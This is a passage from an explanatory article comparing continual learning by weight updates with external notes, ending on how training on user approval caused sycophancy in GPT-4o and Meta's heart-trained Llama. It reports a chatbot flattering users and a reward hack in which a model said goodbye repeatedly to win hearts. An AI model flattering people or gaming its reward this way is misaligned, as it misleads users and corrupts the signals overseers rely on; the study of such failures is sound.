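Here π is the probability the model gives to a token, and y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Training makes a token more probable when A is positive and less probable when it is negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old function name is a single token with a probability of 0.9 before the reply and 0.05 after it. Then A is log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, and training strongly lowers the old name's probability. If the reply is irrelevant to a token, the token's probability stays about the same and A is close to zero. In the researchers' example, a user asks for a plain YES or NO and gets "YES, water is wet". After the user complains, the signal reinforces "YES" and penalizes "water is wet".

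This is much more precise than Composer's single reward for a whole edit. The full objective compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position:

L(θ) = Σ_i KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y_<i) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The bar means training treats the probabilities computed with the reply as a fixed target. In this form, the method can raise the probability of `load_table` directly, even if the model has never written it.

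The experiments, however, use an estimate that needs less compute because it is based on one token at each position. It gives the right update on average over many answers, but an update from a single wrong answer mainly lowers the probability of the old name without specifically raising that of the new one, a weakness Composer shares.

The researchers also give a theoretical argument that the method serves the user. They assume that people choose replies according to how much they value them, and that the model treats a reply as a perfect statistician would, as evidence about which answer the user wanted. Averaged over possible replies, the signal for a whole answer is then

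r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the value of the answer to the user and Z is a normalizing term. The researchers call these assumptions idealized. There is a further problem, which is that Z also depends on the answer. If a user valued an answer equally whatever they went on to reply, the two terms would cancel, and an excellent answer and a terrible one would both score zero. The case for the method therefore rests on its experimental results.

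### Results from logged chats and simulated users

The main experiment used real people's conversations with the older OpenAI models GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, taken from WildFeedback, a collection that selects chats in which users complain, correct the model or ask for a revision. About 14,000 chats included a follow-up message, which gave roughly 50,000 interactions. The researchers trained four small open models on these interactions, two from Qwen3 and two from Olmo3. The data were off-policy, since the models in training had not written the answers.

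The Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion weights, changed as follows on standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality, with an AI judge) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
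| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The Olmo3 models gained less than two points on every benchmark. As a check, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Since imitating the answers made the model worse, the improvement must have come from the users' replies.

Selecting the chats helped. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of the larger collection it comes from. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of the same size instead, its AlpacaEval score still improved, to 50.7, but its score on maths and coding fell from 14.0 to 13.4. This is good evidence that ordinary replies contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show how quickly a model can learn from them, because the researchers made two passes through a fixed collection of old chats, much as a developer would in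 ordinary post-training.

In one test of faster learning, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners and commented on Qwen3-4B's answers. After 50 interactions, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 it won more than 95%. The program updated the weights after every 16 interactions, so the model needed only about three updates to reach the 85% result. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

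Another experiment introduced three compatible preferences, including dislikes of emojis and filler praise, one after another for 500 interactions each. Qwen3-8B learned the later ones without losing the earlier ones.

These users were unusually helpful because the researchers instructed them to comment only on whether an answer fitted their profile. The researchers also told the AI judges to ignore whether the answer was correct. In the summary experiment, the same model played the user and the judge. The results show that a small model can quickly pick up a style from consistent comments, but not that it can learn a fact from someone who mentions it once.

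### Training on lessons instead of replies

A reply is about one answer, but a model may need more general lessons for the next task. In Online Experiential Learning, a method from Dong and colleagues, the model reads records of its own attempts at a task and builds a list of rules or strategies that seem to apply to other cases. Training then uses self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model receives the list in its context and the model in training learns to produce the same probabilities without it. The developer deploys the improved model, collects new attempts and repeats the process.

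Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games with no human users. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid with holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to discover them from messages about what each move did.

Written lessons helped more than raw records of earlier games. On Sokoban, a 4-billion-weight model won 7.5% of games at the start. It won 10.9% with records of earlier games in its context, but only 7.8% after training on those records. With written lessons in its context it won 18.2%, and after training on the lessons it won 21.4%. Dong and colleagues explain that the lessons worked better in the weights because a growing list of lessons fills up the context, while training also lets the model practise on games that the lessons did not come from.

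The lessons also have to suit the model. On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights improved from 7.3% to 31.1% after training on its own lessons, but only to 22.7% with lessons from a 4-billion-weight model. The smaller model's ability to follow unrelated instructions barely changed. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate answers written by the copy with the lessons, that ability clearly declined. This suggests that on-policy training reduces catastrophic forgetting, though a test of one small model on a nine-square grid cannot show that it would do so for a general assistant.

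Online Experiential Learning is a form of batched learning, since each round used 1,280 or 6,400 games. But its written lessons address one of the objections to batches, because they can preserve what happened in a particular workplace, whereas Cursor's loop reduces every session to a reward.

### Deciding how far a correction should reach

Whether training uses a reply or a lesson, it still has to determine where else the correction applies. If the programmer asks for shorter variable names, a shared model should not shorten them for everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, call their solution selective self-learning. The model first splits each message into separate points and then sorts these into three groups:

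- A *Fix* is something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a factual correction.
- A *Spec* is a refinement that fits the request but that a valid answer could do without, such as an analogy from the kitchen.
- A *Null* gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for instance because it is a new request for a poem.

Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request x. A point is a Fix if every answer in V(x) satisfies it and a Spec if only some do.

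The method trains two LoRA adapters. The first learns the Fixes by self-distillation, so that they become default behaviour. A second term in its objective keeps it close to the original model elsewhere. The second adapter learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a short instruction for revising the answer. If the output is APPLY, the first adapter revises the answer once.

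The renamed function shows why the sorting is difficult. The new name is a Fix in a project that uses the latest version of the library, but it would break a project that still uses the old version. The method sorts each point based on the request and any earlier context, so it can sort this one correctly only if they show which version the project uses.

Li and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, on simulated feedback from the MemoryBench benchmark and on 15,000 logged messages from real users in the WildFB collection. With simulated feedback, Qwen3-8B's average score on new tasks rose from 49.2 to 55.9. Ordinary self-distillation, which trains on the whole reply, reached only 49.6, and it left Ministral3-14B slightly below its untrained score. The four external-memory systems did worse than no memory. This supports weight updates, at least where the new tasks differ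 from those in the systems' notes.

Gains from the real messages were smaller. For Ministral, instruction following improved by almost 4 points and general answer quality by 2.5, while knowledge and reasoning stayed level. Training the second adapter on cases where it should leave the answer unchanged was also important. Without these cases, the instruction-following score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, below its level before any training.

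Li and colleagues had another model check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. The feedback met every requirement in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50.4% of the real ones. Matching the two sets by type of task barely narrowed the gap. When Qwen3-8B sorted the real feedback, it classed only 19.4% of the separate points as Fixes. A model that changed its default behaviour after every reply would therefore usually be wrong to do so, and tests with simulated users probably make fast learning look easier than it is.

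Most of this training took place offline. In a test closer to deployment, Li and colleagues trained a model on half of the MemoryBench tasks, had it attempt the other half with simulated users, and then trained it on the new feedback. The second round improved the model further, but training twice on large batches is still far from learning after each message.

### An agent that trains while it works

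OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on a person's own computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind it during use. One part answers requests, another judges earlier answers and a third updates the weights, all at the same time, so the user never waits for training. The judging model examines what happened after each action, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result, and extracts up to two signals from it.

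One signal is a score of +1, 0 or −1, decided by a majority of several votes. The other is a hint, which the judge writes only if the reply explains what to change. For example, "you should have checked the file first" tells the model more than that the user is unhappy. The program adds the hint to the original prompt and uses self-distillation to move the model toward its behaviour with the hint. The total training loss is

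L = w_RL · L_score + w_OPD · L_hint

with both weights set to 1 by default. Scores are available for nearly every action, while hints are rarer but say more.

Poor hints can make training unstable by pulling the model toward words it would hardly ever use. If there are several candidate hints, the program picks the one that changes the model's most probable tokens least, and it limits the size of each adjustment. It also compares probabilities only for the four tokens that are already most probable at each position. The model needed about 10 sessions to learn a preference with four tokens per position, and about 31 with one, as in the simplified self-distillation described above. But comparing only four tokens leaves out all the others, and the name of a function in a private library could easily begin with one of those.

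Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, all played by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted homework answers without the bold text and numbered lists typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. None of them stated this preference in their opening message. The model, Qwen3-4B, counted as successful once its first answer satisfied the user in three consecutive sessions. The system trained the model after every 16 samples. Wang and colleagues compared the system with two external-memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee.

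| Method | Sessions needed with one shared model | Sessions needed with a model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their method adapts faster than external memory, but their results show this only when the three users share a model. When each user had a separate model, the difference disappeared, and Mem0 was clearly faster for the student, at 13.4 sessions to 19.2. This weakens the argument that weight updates are needed to learn what is particular to each person, because the advantage came from pooling users, as it does in Cursor's batches. Pooling may also have been unusually easy here, because each user had a different kind of task and the model could tell from the task which style to use. Two programmers who wanted different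 styles for the same task would pull the shared weights in opposite directions.

A preference trained into the weights takes up no space in the context, unlike notes, which take up space every time the model uses them. The session counts don't include this benefit.

### How far this is from a shared model that learns in seconds

The experiments differ in whose feedback they used and how much of it the model needed before its weights changed for the next user:

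| Experiment | Source of feedback | Amount before the updated model answers again |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, general quality | Logged chats with real users | About 50,000 interactions |
| Self-distillation, personal style | Simulated users | 16 or 32 interactions |
| Online Experiential Learning | Text games without users | 1,280 or 6,400 games |
| Selective self-learning | Logged real messages | 15,000 messages |
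| Selective self-learning, two rounds | Simulated users | Half of the benchmark's training tasks |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users | 16 samples |

None of these experiments updated a model from the reactions of people using it at the time, and none changed the weights after a single message. The self-distillation algorithm, as written, updates the weights after each reply, with no evaluation gate before the next answer, but the researchers ran it in batches. In the two experiments with the smallest batches, the models learned matters of style, which a user can also request in one sentence of standing instructions.

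The models were also small. The largest had 32 billion weights, and in OpenClaw-RL it took 12.5 sessions to adapt, compared with 10.3 for the 4-billion-weight model. At most three simulated users shared a model. A leading developer would have to combine corrections from millions of people, many of whom are mistaken, disagree with each other or want to cause harm. The self-distillation researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell a well-meant correction from a hostile one.

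On this evidence, a shared frontier model that learns within seconds is still a proposal, although the parts it needs exist separately. Recommender systems can distribute new weights within seconds or minutes, and self-distillation can extract a training signal from a sentence. In a decisive test, a programmer would tell a large shared model once that a new version of a library had renamed something, then delete the conversation. Researchers would check whether the model used the new name in the programmer's next session, kept the old name for people with the old version, and did everything else as well as before.

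## The case for fixed weights, with learning kept outside them

Supporters of fixed weights would object to deleting the programmer's conversation in that test. If an assistant can store the new function name and find it again the next morning, they see little reason to train it into the model. They think the developer should change the weights only in tested releases, and whatever the assistant learns during use should stay in text outside the model.

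A formula in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, covers this view and its rivals:

(θ_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(θ_n, s_n, e_n)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system stores outside them, e for new experience such as a user's correction, and U for the procedure that learns from it. U changes θ in batched and per-interaction learning, but changes only s when the model is fixed.

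The programmer's correction could enter s in several ways. The assistant could keep the whole afternoon's conversation in a long context. It could save a note for a search program to retrieve when the library comes up again. A person or another AI agent could also add a line to the standing instructions that the model receives in every session.

All of these leave the lesson in a form that people can read, so if the library renames the function again, the programmer can edit one line. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that people can revise individual records in an external store and keep earlier versions. Once training has spread an experience across the weights, it is much harder to trace its source, limit its effects or delete it.

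The note can also include a condition, such as "in projects that use version 3 or later", which can keep the model from applying the lesson where it is wrong. An employer can store the note on the company's own systems, which matters because developers mostly do not train on business customers' conversations. When the model is replaced, the next one can read the same note, whereas an adapter trained for the old base model would not fit the new one.

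### Amodei's position, and others who doubt that weight updates are needed

In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", according to Transformer. He did not specify a method.

Amodei was more specific in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 13, 2026. He granted that models need far more text than a person to learn from scratch, but said that once trained, they are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens. He added that "the only thing blocking long context is inference", meaning the work of running the model on so much text. He placed learning in context somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. Patel asked why companies build so many practice environments, such as ones that teach models to use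 Slack, if models can learn during use. Amodei replied that Anthropic uses these environments to produce general ability and does not try to cover every skill.

In another interview that month, Amodei said that because deployed agents have fixed weights, their alignment (how well their aims match what people intend) stays constant across a huge number of situations. He was sceptical that continual learning is needed, but said that nobody knows yet. He suggested that preventing AI systems from learning continually might be one way to make them safe, and that an international agreement to do so did not seem hopeless. His remarks are consistent, since continual learning could be feasible and still be unnecessary or unwise. They also favour the kind of product his company sells.

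A note can change what an assistant does as surely as a weight update can, so testing the model without the note does not fully test the system. The advantage of keeping the change in text is that a person can read it before the model uses it.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, calls continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that distracts clever people. He expects larger versions of existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. His claim could be true even if notes and long contexts turned out to be poor substitutes for training.

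### An agent that writes its own rules

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests how much an agent with frozen weights can learn from feedback on its work. The researchers are from The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested, so they have an interest in the result. They have released their data and test software.

The tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Another model, GPT-5.2, plays each customer, following a goal hidden from the agent. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. A program then compares the database with the correct result. Even leading models had published success rates of only about 25%, or about 40% when the relevant documents were already in the context.

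The agent learns as follows:

1. During the conversation, it can search both the policy documents and its own memory. A reminder tells it to check its memory before it responds to the customer's request and to reread any relevant rule before an important action.
2. After the conversation, it learns whether it succeeded. In the "experience" condition it gets only this verdict. In the "instruction" condition, after a failure, it also gets the correct sequence of actions and a list of differences from what it did.
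3. The same model writes a rule in the form "WHEN this situation arises THEN take this action". If it has failed and has only the verdict, it may record only what to avoid, because it does not know the right answer.
4. For rules based on a correction, a program checks that details such as product names and amounts are exact, and sends incomplete rules back.
5. Spark filters out malicious and low-quality notes, merges duplicates and stores each rule with a question that a future agent might ask. Searches mainly match this question.

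A rule for the renamed function might read "WHEN a project uses version 3 or later and has to load a file THEN call `load_table`".

Tablan and colleagues ran all 97 tasks in each of four successive rounds. The memory started empty and grew from task to task. The comparison agent could search the same policy documents but kept nothing between conversations. The researchers also froze the two memories built from corrections and gave each model the other model's memory.

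| Model | What it could use | Success rate over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Rules from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Rules from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude's rules | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Rules from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
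| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral's rules | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral went from 9 successes in the first round to 23 in the fourth, while the agent without memory stayed about level. The agent given corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent without memory never solved. Verdicts alone were enough for 5 of them. A few of these successes may be luck, since the agent without memory had only four attempts at each task and might have solved some on a fifth.

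The best evidence for storing lessons as text comes from swapping the models' memories. Mistral did better with Claude's rules than with its own, and even Claude, by far the stronger model, gained from Mistral's. A company that changed models could therefore keep much of what its agents had learned.

But the agent met the same 97 tasks in every round, and with corrections it had seen the answer to each one it failed. Tablan and colleagues reply that it did not simply store answers, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time and the agent has to recognise which rule applies. This is a fair point about repeated situations, but their results show little sign that the learning carries over to new ones. By the end of the first round the memory held rules from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was no better than without memory, within the margin of chance. Tablan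 and colleagues suggest that the tasks have too little in common for learning one to help with another. If so, the benchmark cannot show whether an agent gets better at banking in general.

Receiving a correction also did not guarantee later success. By the fourth round, the agent had either solved each task at least once or received its solution, but it still succeeded on only 23 of 97 tasks with Mistral and 48 with Claude. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once and always gave correct feedback. They did not train an adapter on the same corrections, so their results don't show whether external memory works better than weight updates.

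### Replit's nightly revisions

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language requests. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described a nightly loop for improving the agent in a panel discussion quoted in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*, and said the loop is now autonomous. An internal agent reads the records of all users' sessions, looks for errors, broken features and signs of frustration, and proposes changes to the Replit agent's instructions. After these go into production, an A/B test compares them with the existing version, and the loop starts again.

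ZenML, which keeps a database of such case studies, describes a larger role for engineers. In its summary, the agents propose fixes and run evaluations, but engineers decide what to ship. The two accounts may describe different stages of the system, or Masad may have meant that everything except the final approval is automatic. Whether engineers approve the changes is important because the system rewrites its own instructions every night.

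The two accounts show that companies use the loop, but neither gives figures for how much it improves the product. Anthropic's announcement of a talk by Replit's Michele Catasta, *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), promises only "compounding overnight gains". Segner (2026), in *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*, describes a similar loop at Warp, another maker of programming tools, but his article is also a vendor's promotion.

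In principle, Replit's loop can learn from fewer sessions than Cursor's training. A model that reads a failed session can often identify what went wrong, so a few sessions may be enough to justify a new instruction, whereas Cursor needs a huge batch to detect a small difference in reward. But the new instruction reaches every user who receives that version, so the loop lacks the separation between customers that makes private notes attractive.

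### Kept conversations against notes

If stored text is to replace training, it matters how a system stores it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of storing it on six kinds of task, from forecasting sales to finding faults in code. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats, and it scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

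Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every question. Their measure of learning is

gain = (r_exp − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

where r_exp and r_fresh are the average scores with and without experience and r_max is the best possible score. If an agent averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement. Three models allow a direct comparison between methods (gains in percent, with 95% confidence intervals):

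| Model | Kept conversation | Notepad the model edits | Retrieved memories (Mem0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | not reported |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the conversation works better than dedicated memory systems. The best result supports this, as does the result for ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons. With GPT-5.4, ACE gained only 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for keeping the conversation. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as keeping the conversation did, and with Gemini, the notepad gained slightly more, though the intervals overlap. A more cautious reading is that current note-taking often loses useful information, and that the loss depends on the model and the system.

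The best gain was only about a quarter of what was possible. Agents held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback contradicted them, and in some notes they recorded accidental patterns as general rules. Each sequence had only tens of questions, which favours keeping past conversations in the context because they are unlikely to outgrow it.

*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer assignments. Its 120 tasks each have five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that an old processor design lacks, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of models and agent software, all with frozen weights and memory that lasted from task to task. The best, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished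 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores measure learning only indirectly. A submission must meet every criterion for its level, about 27 on average, and a failure ends the task, so all later levels count as failed. Feedback and one chance to revise raised the median score by 5.3 points, but part of that gain may come from the second attempt alone. The results show that frozen models with memory are far from mastering such work, but not that weight updates would help.

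### What text may fail to carry

The most obvious difficulty is the limited size of the context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens, which the publication Transformer equates to 25 novels, but an agent can produce that much text fairly quickly. If a coding agent read and wrote 200,000 tokens a day, an invented but modest figure, it would fill a million-token context in five working days. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also disputes that inference is the only obstacle, since models can become much less accurate as the context grows, even within the supported length.

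Summarising is the usual way to fit notes into a limited context, but a summary can drop details that turn out to matter later. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by a researcher in the field, accepts that no context can hold unlimited notes. It adds that developers cannot train a model on unlimited documents or on the lessons of every conversation either. They therefore have to choose what to keep whether they store it in notes or train it into the weights.

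A larger store also makes search harder. A new note can push an old one so far down the search results that the agent never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". A search may also miss a note because the wording differs, as when the programmer asks the assistant to "bring in the sales figures" and the relevant note is about `load_table`. A model with that name in its weights would not need to search. Developers can reduce these problems by putting frequently needed rules in the standing instructions, and by keeping the original transcripts so that they can re-index them better later. Neither remedy helps if nobody recorded the lesson.

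Critics also doubt that notes can convey a skill. Transformer compares a frozen model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Leonard can look up a fact, but a note about parallel parking would not make him good at it. Defenders can reply that language models are far better at following written instructions than people are at learning to park from a description, and that a model's notes can include working code.

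The experiments with per-interaction learning support both sides. Notes did about as well as separate models for each user in OpenClaw-RL, but worse than no memory in selective self-learning. Larger models than those tested may make better use of written advice.

Stored text can also be wrong, and someone may have planted it. Tablan and colleagues let the agent save rules only after the outcome is known, so that a confident mistake made mid-conversation is not saved as a rule. They also forbid later notes to contradict or weaken a verified rule. This protects good rules from careless edits, but it would also protect a bad rule based on mistaken feedback. Someone who notices a bad note can delete it, and if each customer has a separate store, the damage stays with that customer. A shared store lacks this protection, although sharing also allowed Claude to benefit from Mistral's rules.

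A compromise between the two sides is to combine notes and retrieval with occasional training on what they contain. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* suggests that this combination may be sufficient, but that cost and technical difficulty often prevent it. A developer with fixed models could combine them at each release by training the next version on lessons that had proved useful and that customers had agreed to share. The new function name would stay in a note for a few months, then be trained into the weights of the next version, which would go through the ordinary tests.

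### A test over months of work

None of these studies made the comparison needed to tell whether notes are enough between releases. Researchers would give copies of one large model the same job for several months, with the same feedback. One copy would keep nothing, one would keep its conversations for as long as they fit in its context, one would write and retrieve notes, and one would have an adapter trained every day. A fifth could combine notes with the adapter. All would have the same budget, which would have to cover reading long contexts and training.

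The job would have to change along the way, as when a software library renames a function, and the final tests would use new tasks instead of repeats. After a failure, the researchers could follow a sequence of checks from *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* to see whether the system still had the lesson, found it and used it, and whether using it helped. They would also try to remove one customer's lessons from each copy and measure what remained.

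If the copy with notes did as well as the adapter on new tasks, even in the later months, developers would have little reason to change weights between releases. If the adapter's lead grew, the checks would help explain why. A system that failed to find the right notes would need a better search. If it found and followed the right notes but still did worse than the adapter, that would be strong evidence that some skills have to be in the weights.

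## Does training on users' reactions make a model better or only more pleasing?

The programmer's reactions may be wrong, which is a problem both for an adapter trained on them and for a file of notes about them. The new function name is easy to check, because the code either runs or fails. But suppose the programmer asks whether a plan for restructuring the project makes sense, the assistant calls it excellent, and the programmer clicks thumbs-up. If the plan fails three months later, nobody will change the rating.

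Training on that click makes praise more likely, whether or not the plan was good. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when criticism would be more useful *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and rated their own likelihood of using the model again 13% higher.

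*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two instructed to be agreeable to different degrees, and one left unmodified. When a user in a benchmark kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version got 81.9% of questions right, the unmodified one 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

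However, participants did not rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the unmodified one, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. Their results suggest that training on ratings would make a model less likely to correct people, but would do less to increase flattery in a model that already agrees a lot. People may also have disliked the accurate version's manner, since it was instructed to point out flaws and hold its ground, and a more tactful version might have been rated higher.

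### Who reacts, and when

Explicit ratings are easy to interpret, but few people give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message, which about 0.1% of messages get. Hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. If a programmer gets the right function name and goes back to work without leaving a heart, a training program that counts missing hearts as negative examples will treat that answer as a failure.

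Implicit behaviour, such as keeping an edit or continuing a conversation, covers far more people than ratings do because nobody has to click anything, but it is harder to interpret. A programmer may keep an edit because it is right, because its fault has not shown up yet or because a deadline is close. Follow-up messages leave out everyone who departs after one answer. In the dataset used in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations ended this way, and those users may have been happy or unhappy with the answer. Some follow-ups are much better evidence than a rating, though. If the programmer runs the code and pastes in the error, the message records what happened when the code ran.

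Most outcomes come later, such as whether the code still works next month or the restructured project is easier to maintain. These outcomes are closest to what matters, but they have many causes besides the assistant's answer, and the developer may never learn of them. Companies can most easily measure whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that new users whose first-day feedback had a share of hearts ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. That is the difference between a 50% chance of returning and a chance of about 52%. This is a correlation, and people may return to an assistant because it flatters them.

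### How ChatGPT became a flatterer in April 2025

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, went wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, covers the training and testing.

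The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

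OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

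A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let P be the main reward, U the reward from user ratings and *w* the weight on ratings:

R = (1 − *w*)P + *w*U

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.5 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of *w* = 0.2 on U, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At *w* = 0.4, the flattering one does, 0.72 to 0.68. The two are equal when *w* is one third, so a few modest changes in the same direction can reverse the model's behaviour even if none of them would do so alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published neither the actual weights nor results for a version trained without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

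OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. That test measured ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so it measured the same kind of approval that training had just raised. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

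Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems of personality, reliability and deception block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, consider trials with volunteers before launch and announce even small updates. These changes are sensible, but hands-on testing would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle like Cursor's. OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that.

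### Meta trains a model to earn hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta deliberately trained a model on users' approval at different strengths and measured the effects. They first built a reward model, P[Love], to predict the chance that a user would give a response a heart. They trained it on a million conversations, 100,000 of which included a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with how many hearts those versions had received in live tests.

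They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. During training, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and the program trained the model on the best one. All three versions used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight for hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

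| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain in the last row is clear, but it amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

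The reported losses in helpfulness of 4% and 16% are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers. In such models, a difference *d* between two scores corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. If Meta kept the original scale, the drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That is a moderate loss in exchange for what was mostly a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

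Saying "bye" was a reward hack. People give hearts when they leave, so messages that contained the word were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the third version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the answer also scores high on helpfulness, which would allow a farewell at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

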